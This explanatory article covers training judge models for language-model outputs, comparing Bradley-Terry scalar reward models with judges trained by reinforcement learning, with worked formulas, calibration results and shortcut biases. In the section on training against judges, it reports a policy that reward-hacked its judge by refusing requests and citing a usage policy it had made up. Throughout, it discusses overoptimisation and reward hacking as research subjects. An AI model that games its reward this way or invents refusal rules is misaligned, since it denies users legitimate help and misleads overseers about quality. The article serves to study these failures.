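# Reward modelling and reinforcement learning for building judge models: interpretability, overoptimisation and computational cost

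## What a judge model is and the two ways to train one

A judge model is an AI model, nearly always a large language model, that scores another model's response or picks the better of two. Developers use judge models for outputs such as essays, summaries and advice, where no program can check the answer and paying people to read every output is slow and expensive. There are two main ways to train a judge model. A developer can train a model to produce a score directly from a response, or can use reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes out a judgement, rewarding each verdict that matches a known label.

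*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a judge model comparing two answers. A user asks a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. One assistant, LLaMA-13B, replies with three near-copies of the same phrase about increasing the money supply. The other, Vicuna-13B, writes a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as the judge, wrote that LLaMA's answer was repetitive and short of clear examples, and picked Vicuna's as more helpful, relevant and detailed. Most readers would pick the same one, but a judge can reach a reasonable verdict for partly wrong reasons. GPT-4's rationale (the reasons a judge writes for its verdict) also calls Vicuna's answer accurate, although that answer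 suggests that bond-buying may push mortgage rates up, when it usually pushes them down.

The most familiar use of a judge is evaluation. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A judge can also choose among several samples from one model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes this procedure, known as best-of-N, in which a model generates N summaries and the judge scores each one so that the highest-scoring can be kept. A third use is to supply the reward while another model is being trained. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) adds a fourth, filtering the data for fine-tuning.

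A judge that does well at one of these jobs may do badly at another. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a judge whose scores had a moderate overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Used for best-of-N, it captured only 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have given over a random pick. Best-of-N depends on telling apart answers to the same prompt, but an overall correlation can come mostly from differences between prompts.

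### Preference data

Both ways of training start from preference data, meaning records of which response people or a stronger model preferred, or how they rated each one. The simplest record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Comparisons are more common than ratings because people struggle to give consistent absolute numbers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found this in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, so they asked labellers to pick the best of four options. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons.

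The labels are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a judge trained on such labels also learns from the disagreements. Many labels don't come from a person deliberately comparing responses. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) starts from Reddit votes on short stories. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model, rated each response from 0 to 9. For many of the pairs in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model answered a distorted version of the user's instruction, and that answer was labelled the worse one. A judge's reported accuracy measures how often it agrees with labels like these.

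A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, and a pairwise judge compares two. Pairwise judging can pick up differences that separate scores miss, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Pairwise judges also have position bias, a tendency to favour the first answer or, less often, the second. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time on a deliberately hard test with very similar answers. A pointwise judge avoids this bias, but coarse scores produce ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports ties in about 67% of its comparisons. A pointwise judge can be trained from pairwise labels alone, as Whitehouse and colleagues did by rewarding the judge when it gave the better response the higher score.

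### RLHF and its objective

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model produces an output and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward outputs become more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For a language model, this means the probability it assigns to each possible response, given a prompt. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the language-model version is simpler than the classical one because an episode consists of one prompt and one complete response, and the reward usually applies to the response as a whole.

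In a video game, the environment supplies the reward. Nothing comparable exists for "a helpful answer", so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a learned reward model in the environment's place. Ouyang and colleagues set out the standard three steps in their work on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT:

1. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations written by people, using about 13,000 prompts. The model in training here is the future chatbot.
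2. They fitted a separate reward model to labellers' rankings of responses, using 33,000 prompts. This step is supervised learning, with no reinforcement learning in it, and the usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons.
3. They trained the chatbot from step 1 by reinforcement learning to score well under the reward model from step 2. This took 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

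The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the chatbot had 175 billion.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, gives the objective of step 3 in its usual form:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, meaning the chatbot. $D$ is the collection of training prompts, $x$ is one prompt from it, and $y$ is a response the chatbot samples for that prompt. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before reinforcement learning, normally the model from step 1.

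KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses from the current policy. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for that movement. If training has made a response eight times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 2.08, so $\beta=0.1$ subtracts about 0.21 from that response's score. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point, even when moving further would increase its reward.

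The penalty is needed because the reward model's score is only a proxy for quality. The model was trained on a limited set of responses, often from an early version of the chatbot, and its scores become less trustworthy as the chatbot's responses move away from that set. Ziegler and colleagues describe the KL term as a way to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid. Far outside that range, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which is called overoptimisation or reward hacking. The KL term measures only distance, not whether a response is good, and some developers drop it. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero by default because they saw no better performance with the term.

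### When the judge is the product

Ordinary RLHF uses both reward modelling and reinforcement learning, so there is no choice to make between them. Reward modelling trains the reward model, which is then used in reinforcement learning to train the chatbot, the final product. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, from early 2024, criticised the field for treating reward models as mere intermediate artefacts of training.

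The choice arises when the developer wants the judge itself. One option is to stop after step 2, since the fitted reward model already scores responses and is therefore a judge. This is the usual kind of direct score predictor, a judge that outputs a score or a preference probability without first writing out reasoning.

The other option is to train the judge itself as the policy. Its prompt is the user's question with the two candidate answers, and its output is a rationale that ends in a verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the standard reward, which is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and 0 if it does not. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the verdict. The same paper calls this the dominant way to train such judges, usually with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several outputs per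 prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In the bond question, if the label is Vicuna's answer and five of eight sampled judgements pick it, training makes those five more likely and the other three less likely.

Training a text-writing judge by reinforcement learning doesn't require a learned reward model. The reward comes from looking up a label, which can come from the same preference data used to fit a direct score predictor. The terminology is confusing because the literature calls text-writing judges "generative reward models" whether or not they were trained by reinforcement learning.

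Reward models came first. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) fitted a reward function to people's choices between pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and simultaneously trained simulated robots and Atari players on it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a language model, GPT-2, in 2019, and InstructGPT applied it to a general assistant in 2022. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues gave systematic evidence that a strong chatbot could judge with only a prompt. In early 2024, Interconnects still preferred scalar scores for training but expected text-writing judges to become as good or better in the long run. Judges trained to reason followed in 2025. One of them, J1, was trained with GRPO on 22,000 synthetic pairs, and *JudgePanel* (2026) lists JudgeLRM,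 Think-J and CompassJudger-2 as others in the same line of work.

### Training a judge and training against a judge

When a judge is itself trained by reinforcement learning, one project can include two reinforcement learning runs, each with a different policy. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on the language model of that name, describes two such runs. In the first, the policy was the judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which lost reward for each point of difference between its predicted ratings and the labelled ones. In the second, the policy was Nemotron 3 Nano, and the trained judge supplied the reward. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) describes the same sequence for CompassMax-V3-Thinking. The developers trained the judge with GRPO, froze it, and then gave the new model a reward of 1 whenever the judge rated its output at least as good as a reference answer.

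| Arrangement | Model in training | What it trains against | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score predictor | The judge | Preference labels, by supervised learning | A judge that outputs a score or probability |
| RL-trained judge | The judge, as policy | A match between its verdict and the label | A judge that writes a rationale and a verdict |
| Policy trained against a judge | The model being judged | The scores or verdicts of a finished judge of either kind | A chatbot or other assistant |

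It is less obvious where some judges fit in the table. Raychev and colleagues' "Answer-Only" judges, language models that emit a single letter, A or B, are also direct score predictors, though not scalar ones. "Reasoning judge" is a wider term than "RL-trained judge", because it covers any judge that writes out reasoning before its verdict. GPT-4 in the bond example reasoned because it was prompted to. Liu and colleagues first trained their reasoning judges to imitate the written reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, and the reinforcement learning that followed mainly reduced malformed outputs, from 5–10% of cases to under 1%.

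A direct score predictor is hard to interpret because it outputs only a number. It takes little compute to run because it writes no reasoning. It can be wrong and can overfit its training data, but overoptimisation in the RLHF sense can occur only when someone selects outputs or trains a model against its score.

An RL-trained judge produces reasoning that people can read, but the reasoning may not explain the verdict, because an outcome reward depends only on the verdict. GPT-4's rationale on the bond question would have earned the full reward despite its mistaken praise for accuracy. The judge can also learn shortcuts to the label, such as favouring one position. Whitehouse and colleagues counter this position bias by rewarding the judge only if it is right in both orders. Training takes more compute because it samples several judgements for every example, and so does each later verdict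 because the model has to generate its reasoning.

Overoptimisation becomes the central problem when a policy trains against either judge, because training favours whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. Interpretability then matters because it affects whether a person reading the scores or rationales can notice this happening. Training also takes more computation, because the judge has to grade every response the policy samples. Liu and colleagues used four GPU nodes to train the policy and another four just to run the reasoning judge.

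Experiments support distinguishing the two kinds of training. Raychev and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both label their data with a gold judge, a stronger evaluator that the experiment treats as the truth. Raychev and colleagues found that RL-trained reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size they tried. Yet policies trained against the Answer-Only judges reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched settings. Liu and colleagues found nearly the reverse. After fine-tuning, their reasoning and non-reasoning judges differed much less on a fixed test, but policies trained against the non-reasoning judges ended in severe reward hacking, while policies trained against the main reasoning judges scored very well with the gold judge. When the researchers read the outputs of the strongest of these policies, they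 found that it was refusing requests and citing a usage policy it had made up. In neither study did the fixed test predict how the policies would turn out. The studies differ in task, training algorithm and how the reasoning judges learned, so they do not settle which kind of judge is better to train against.

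## Predicting a preference score directly

The usual way to predict a preference score directly is with a scalar reward model, a language model whose final layer has been changed to output one number instead of predicting the next word.

### From language model to scorer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called a hidden state, at each one. Its word-prediction head then turns a hidden state into a number for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, a hidden state has 4,096 entries and the head has about 128,000 outputs. To build a scalar reward model, a developer removes this head and attaches a linear layer with a single output:

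$$r_\theta(x,y)=w^\top h_\theta(x,y)+b$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $h_\theta$ is the hidden state at the response's last token. The vector $w$ holds one weight for each entry of the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. The symbol $\theta$ stands for everything that training adjusts, normally the whole network as well as the new layer. Developers use the last token's hidden state because the model processes text from left to right, so only that state can reflect the complete response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for the size of the network.

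Preference labels supply only a choice between responses, not a correct value for $r$, so the developer needs a rule that connects two scores to a choice. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, gives each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert derives the modern form by writing each strength as $e^{r}$ and dividing top and bottom by the preferred response's term. With $r^+$ for the preferred response's score and $r^-$ for the rejected one's:

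$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x)=\frac{e^{r^+}}{e^{r^+}+e^{r^-}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}}=\sigma(r^+-r^-)$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

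Suppose the model scores the preferred response at 2.0 and the rejected one at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the preference probability is $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$ and the loss is $-\log 0.82=0.20$. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.50 and a loss of 0.69. If the model swapped the two scores, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

The strength of the correction from each pair is $1-\sigma(r^+-r^-)$, which is 0.18 in the example, 0.50 for a tie and 0.82 for the reversed scores. Pairs scored in the wrong order therefore get a larger correction than pairs with similar scores, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* states that pairs with similar scores get the largest. If a pair is mislabelled and the model had ranked it correctly, the model gets a large correction in the wrong direction.

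Disagreement among labellers also affects the scores. If 73% of people prefer one response to another, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1.0, because $\sigma(1.0)$ is 0.73. Most datasets have just one label per pair, so the model has to learn such proportions from similar pairs.

Developers usually train on the data only once, to avoid overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues also had to keep all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training batch, because the comparisons overlap so much that shuffling them led to overfitting.

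Many researchers have tried to improve on the plain loss, but it is still hard to beat, and the strongest public scalar models use it. Lambert describes how Llama 2 added a term that required a larger score gap when labellers had expressed a stronger preference. Meta dropped the term in Llama 3 because its gains diminished at scale. *ResponseRank* (2025) used preference strength to match the final Bradley-Terry result on one benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs.

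### What the scores leave open

Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The same holds for any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt:

$$\big[r(x,y^+)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y^-)+c(x)\big]=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)$$

The amount added to the scores can differ for each prompt, provided that both responses in each training pair answer the same prompt. A model that scores typical poems around 3 and typical programs around −2 fits the labels exactly as well as one with those levels swapped. In practice, one network produces all the scores, so the levels won't be random, but the loss doesn't make them meaningful.

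This does no harm when a judge ranks several answers to one prompt, as in best-of-N. It also leaves the best policy in RLHF unchanged, since $c(x)$ adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. But it makes a fixed cut-off unreliable, such as keeping every response that scores above 1.0 when filtering training data. Average scores are also unreliable for comparing two chatbots unless both answered the same prompts.

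There are partial remedies. With a fixed list of items, statisticians require the scores to sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests subtracting a running mean from a reward model's scores, but this removes only one overall constant and leaves the differences between prompts. Collecting comparisons between answers to different prompts is more thorough, because the two prompts' constants no longer cancel and the labels help determine them. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows such comparisons, and argues that they can make labels more reliable because the two responses tend to differ more in quality.

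The scale of the scores, unlike their level, affects the predicted probability. Doubling both scores in the example raises it from 0.82 to 0.95. We can therefore infer something about confidence from the difference between two scores, but not from a single score.

Even the probability for a pair is ambiguous. A value near 0.5 may mean that the responses are equally good, that people disagree about them, or that the model lacks the knowledge to predict a preference. The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie and can't separate these cases. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) addresses the last two. Its scoring head outputs a mean and a spread, and the spread represents variation in people's preferences. Lou, Yan and colleagues also trained three such models and treated differences between their outputs as a sign of missing knowledge. Using this second method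 with Bradley-Terry models requires comparing the score differences between responses instead of the raw scores, because each model can have its own arbitrary level for a prompt. Two models may therefore give different raw scores to every response but predict the same preferences.

### Other ways to read out a score

Lou and colleagues avoided the problem of arbitrary levels by training on ratings from HelpSteer2, which scores each response on several attributes. They then combined the predictions in a weighted sum. The loss is the squared gap between the predicted score and the rating, so adding a constant to every prediction makes it worse. The scores therefore keep the scale of the ratings, but they also inherit the ratings' inconsistency. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the new data. On a base model that had not seen HelpSteer2, ordinary regression raised accuracy on a standard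 test from 84.4% to 88.3%, and predicting a spread raised it to 89.9%. On a base model that had already trained on the dataset, the full method gained only 0.4 points.

A pairwise preference model reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. It catches small differences between responses. It can also represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which a single score per response can't. But it can't score a response alone, and it is prone to position bias. The accuracy gain looks small. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists four-benchmark averages of 69.0 for DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter pairwise model and 68.6 for its Bradley-Terry model of the same size. Without RewardBench, which has known contamination problems, the Bradley-Terry model averages higher.

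A developer can also keep the word-prediction head and train the model to emit a single token, "A" or "B", as Raychev and colleagues did for their Answer-Only judges. If the head gives the two letters the values $z_A$ and $z_B$, and all other tokens are ignored, the probability of "A" is $\sigma(z_A-z_B)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that the model computes both values in one pass over the whole pair.

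A judge can output a rating token in the same way. Taking only the most probable rating discards information and causes ties. The expected score avoids this by weighting each rating by its probability. Suppose a judge assigns the ratings 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for one response, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The most probable rating is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.2 and 3.8.

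*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* trains such a distribution from pairs alone, by maximising the probability that a rating drawn for the preferred response exceeds one drawn for the rejected response:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\sum_{s} p^+(s)\sum_{s'<s}p^-(s')$$

If the preferred response is equally likely to get a 4 or a 5, and the rejected one a 3 or a 4, the preferred response has a 0.75 probability of getting the higher rating. The remaining 0.25 is the probability that both get a 4, which the objective counts as a failure. Training therefore pushes preferred responses towards the top rating and rejected ones towards the bottom, regardless of their actual quality. To counter this, the developers added labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie parts of the rating scale to absolute quality.

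### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80% of the responses it marks as 80% likely to be correct should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by probability, takes the gap between the average prediction and the true frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. ECE isn't enough on its own, because a judge that always outputs the overall success rate has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

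More accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) converted the scores of public reward models into probabilities that each of four responses was the best. The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following instructions exactly. They suggest that confidence is less reliable in these last two areas because one small slip can ruin an answer.

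*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports the most direct test of calibration inside reinforcement learning. The judge is a language model in the 27-billion-parameter class with a trained readout head. It receives a mathematics problem, a response and the question of whether the final answer is correct. It then outputs a probability for each option without generating text or seeing the reference answer. Each probability takes one forward pass (one run of the text through the network). The judge answers twice, with the options in opposite orders, and averaging the two results removes much of the bias towards one position.

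The researchers then corrected the averaged probability $p$ with two fitted numbers:

$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right),\qquad a=1.036,\; b=-0.556$$

A raw probability of 0.80 becomes 0.71. They fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then kept them fixed, although their offline tests suggest that about 100 labels can be enough.

They then used the finished judge to train a separate policy, Qwen3-1.7B, for 100 steps of GRPO, and repeated the run with other rewards, changing nothing else. One of these rewards came from a "softmax judge", which used the same underlying language model, prompt and correction procedure but took its probability from the ordinary word-prediction head. The table gives the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems held out from training.

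| Reward used to train the policy | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random reward | 72.8% |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

On the 25,600 answers that the policy produced in each run, the calibrated judge had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the softmax judge. The random-reward run shows that reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the gain. As a reward, the calibrated judge also did as well as the answer key, even though it was never given a correct answer.

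The evidence that calibration itself improved the policy is much weaker. The policy trained with the calibrated judge scored 1.3 points higher than the one trained with the softmax judge, but the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1, so the two judges may train equally good policies. GRPO may partly explain the small difference. In 57% of its groups, all eight answers to a problem were right or all eight were wrong, so a better judge could add little.

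The experiment was also narrow, with one small policy, one random seed and only mathematics problems, and 100 steps is a short time for a policy to find a judge's weaknesses. The judge was far larger than the policy, so some of the gain may simply come from training a weak model with feedback from a stronger one. Both authors work at FuturixAI, which built the judge. The judge was also less well calibrated on harder problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge's average predicted probability of correctness was 0.28, while the true rate was 0.17. In a separate offline test on code, only 74% of the answers that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct.

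Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a scalar reward model offline but didn't train a policy against it. Applying the sigmoid to its single scores gave an average probability of 0.90, while the true rate was 0.47. This error is less serious than it seems, because Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix the level of a single score. After the two-number correction with 100 labels, the scalar model's ECE fell from 0.455 to 0.073. The correction preserves the order of the scores, so it can't help a model that ranks wrong answers above right ones. The scalar model remained worse than the new judge at separating correct from incorrect answers, but it was better on two benchmarks made of preference pairs, the kind of data it had been trained on.

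### Training data and the strongest models

Tens of thousands of pairs can be enough to train a scalar reward model for one kind of task. *IdeaReward* (2026) scores research ideas after training on 19,670 pairs built automatically from peer reviews, citation counts and the judgements of language models. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 20,160 human choices between websites. The model predicted people's choices 70.2% of the time when it was also given recordings of an AI agent using each site, compared with 69.1% for the best prompted judge.

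With less data than that, a smaller model can be the better choice. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) left the language model unchanged and trained a network with under 0.6 million parameters on the vectors it produced. They varied the number of pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%. When labels were few or very noisy, the small network matched or beat a language-model scorer built on Gemma 2B. On helpfulness data, the larger model improved more with additional and cleaner labels.

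General-purpose judges need far more. The strongest public scalar models are from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which trained eight models of up to 8 billion parameters on 26 million pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million, with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. An experimental version also used the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, and scored higher still. Although the models date from July 2025, *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama version as the best scalar model in its comparison, and *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) still has the series at the top of its table. These comparisons cover only public models, and some leading developers have moved away from scalar scoring. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that DeepSeek-V4 replaced it with a judge that writes text and follows a rubric.

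People and language models labelled the Skywork data in two stages. In the first, annotators checked pairs using search engines, code execution and other AI models. Language models then used the human-checked pairs as examples to label similar ones, concentrating on cases that the current reward model got wrong. This produced about a million pairs over eight rounds. The second stage used no new human labels. It kept pairs whose existing label agreed with the reward model and sent the others to language models for relabelling. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, served as a further filter.

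Checking the preference pairs seems to have mattered more than the number of pairs. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, whereas about 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture were enough to beat the previous best public model, which had 70 billion parameters. In a smaller test, the average score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they had written guidance and the full set of tools.

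### Shortcuts

A preference label records which response won but not why. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that this leaves the model to rely on whatever surface features correlate with winning. Length is the best-known such feature. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses appear too often among the preferred ones in preference datasets. Labellers can also pass on their own weaknesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident but wrong answer.

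*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar models, including three from the Skywork series, for such shortcuts. The researchers had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older model gave the padded answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen the training data to reduce length bias, erred the other way and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. All five gave higher scores to confident wording, and putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The researchers also found that scores were affected by the order of answer options and by how closely a response resembled the writing style of particular language models.

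Style can outweigh substance in a scalar model's scores. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected cases where people preferred the response with the less appealing style, and tested five scalar models on them. Four of the models chose correctly between 20% and 36% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The cases were selected to be difficult, so these figures don't describe ordinary performance.

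Better data helps a great deal. RM-Bench is a benchmark that varies style and content separately. On its hardest style condition, the first Skywork model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.3%, and its successor, trained on the 26 million curated pairs, scored 86.5%.

Researchers can also correct a finished model, because its score is a weighted sum of the hidden state. Liu, Miao and colleagues estimated the direction in which hidden states move as a response becomes longer or more confident, then reduced the part of $w$ that points that way and left the rest of the network unchanged. In the case with the largest gain, accuracy on the style conflicts rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Fein and colleagues removed similar directions from the hidden state itself, which worked for length, expressed uncertainty and answer order, but not for flattery or sensitivity to a model's writing style.

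Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that length, flattery and confident wording tend to occur together and each carry some information about quality, so a model that can no longer use length may rely more on the other two. A developer who checks only for length could then mistake the change for an improvement.

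## Training a judge by reinforcement learning

An RL-trained judge can learn from the same preference labels as a scalar reward model, but training adjusts the judge's written judgments instead of a pair of scores.

### One training step

The judge is the policy here, and the models that wrote the responses don't change. Suppose a training example holds a prompt, responses A and B, and a label in favour of A. GRPO then works as follows:

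1. The judge reads the prompt and both responses and samples eight judgments. Each consists of some reasoning followed by a verdict, "A" or "B".
2. A program extracts each verdict and gives the judgment a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better or worse the judgment did than its group.
4. It raises the probability of every token in judgments with a positive advantage, and lowers it in judgments with a negative one.

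For a judgment with reward $R_i$ in a group of $G$, the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If six of the eight verdicts are correct, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct verdict gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, which is larger in magnitude because wrong verdicts are rarer. With seven of eight correct, the one wrong verdict would get −2.65.

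If all eight judgments in a group are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the example. The same happens when all eight are wrong, although those are the pairs the judge most needs to learn from. A judge that is right with probability $p$ on a pair produces a uniform group of eight with probability $p^8+(1-p)^8$. This is 10% when $p$ is 0.75 and 66% when $p$ is 0.95, so more examples become useless as the judge improves. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) filters out such groups when training TIR-Judge, a judge that can run code.

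GRPO computes the advantage from the verdict alone but applies it to the whole judgment, including the reasoning. A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so GRPO also reinforces reasoning that had nothing to do with the correct verdict. Some developers therefore add a separate reward for sound rationales.

GRPO limits how far one batch of judgments can change the judge. Once a token's probability has risen by a set proportion since the judge wrote the judgment, GRPO stops pushing it up. Xu and colleagues set this limit at 30%, so a token that started at 0.20 gets no further push above 0.26. A KL penalty restrains the judge over the whole run. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective of the same form as the RLHF objective, with the judge replacing the chatbot and a frozen copy of the judge as the reference.

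### Rewards for verdicts and scores

Most of these judges receive their main reward for matching the label. J1 gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while RM-R1 gets 1 or −1. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also uses 1 and −1 for its judge, DeepSeek-GRM, which rates every response from 1 to 10 and gets 1 only if the labelled best response has the highest rating.

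Whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1 should make no difference under standard GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same. But when Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for J1's wrong verdicts, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on JudgeBench and fell by 6.3 on FollowBenchEval. These benchmarks have only 350 and 205 pairs, so much of the change is probably chance.

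Rewarding the judge only when it is right in both orders has a clearer effect. If every pair appears in both orders, a judge that always picks the first response receives an average reward of 0.5 from label matching, but nothing under this rule. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the rule on the 8-billion-parameter J1, using a benchmark of response pairs with known correct answers. The share of verdicts that flipped with the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in either order alone fell by less than a percentage point. A pointwise version of J1 did better still, scoring the correct response higher in 53.8% of pairs and giving tied scores in 9.4%.

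If the training data contains ratings, the reward can depend on how close the judge's score $\hat{s}$ comes to the reference score $s^*$. A common choice for such a penalty is the squared distance:

$$R=-(\hat{s}-s^*)^2$$

If the reward is the negative squared distance between the judge's score $\hat{s}$ and the reference score $s^*$, $-(\hat{s}-s^*)^2$, an error of one point brings a penalty of 1 and an error of three points a penalty of 9. With absolute distance, $-|\hat{s}-s^*|$, the penalties are 1 and 3. The choice of reward also affects what the judge learns when people disagree. Suppose four out of ten people rate a response 1, three rate it 2 and three rate it 5. A judge rewarded only for exact matches does best by answering 1, the most common rating. Under absolute distance the best answer is the median, 2, and under squared distance it is the mean, 2.5.

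*DramaChain Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated short dramas, includes judges that learn from average human ratings on a five-point scale. For each criterion, the main reward is $1-|\hat{s}-s^*|/4$, where $\hat{s}$ is the judge's score and $s^*$ is the average human rating. A score of 3.2 for a video that people rated 4.0 therefore gets a reward of 0.8. The full reward adds a term for format, with a weight of 0.2, and a term for attributing defects correctly, with a weight of 0.3.

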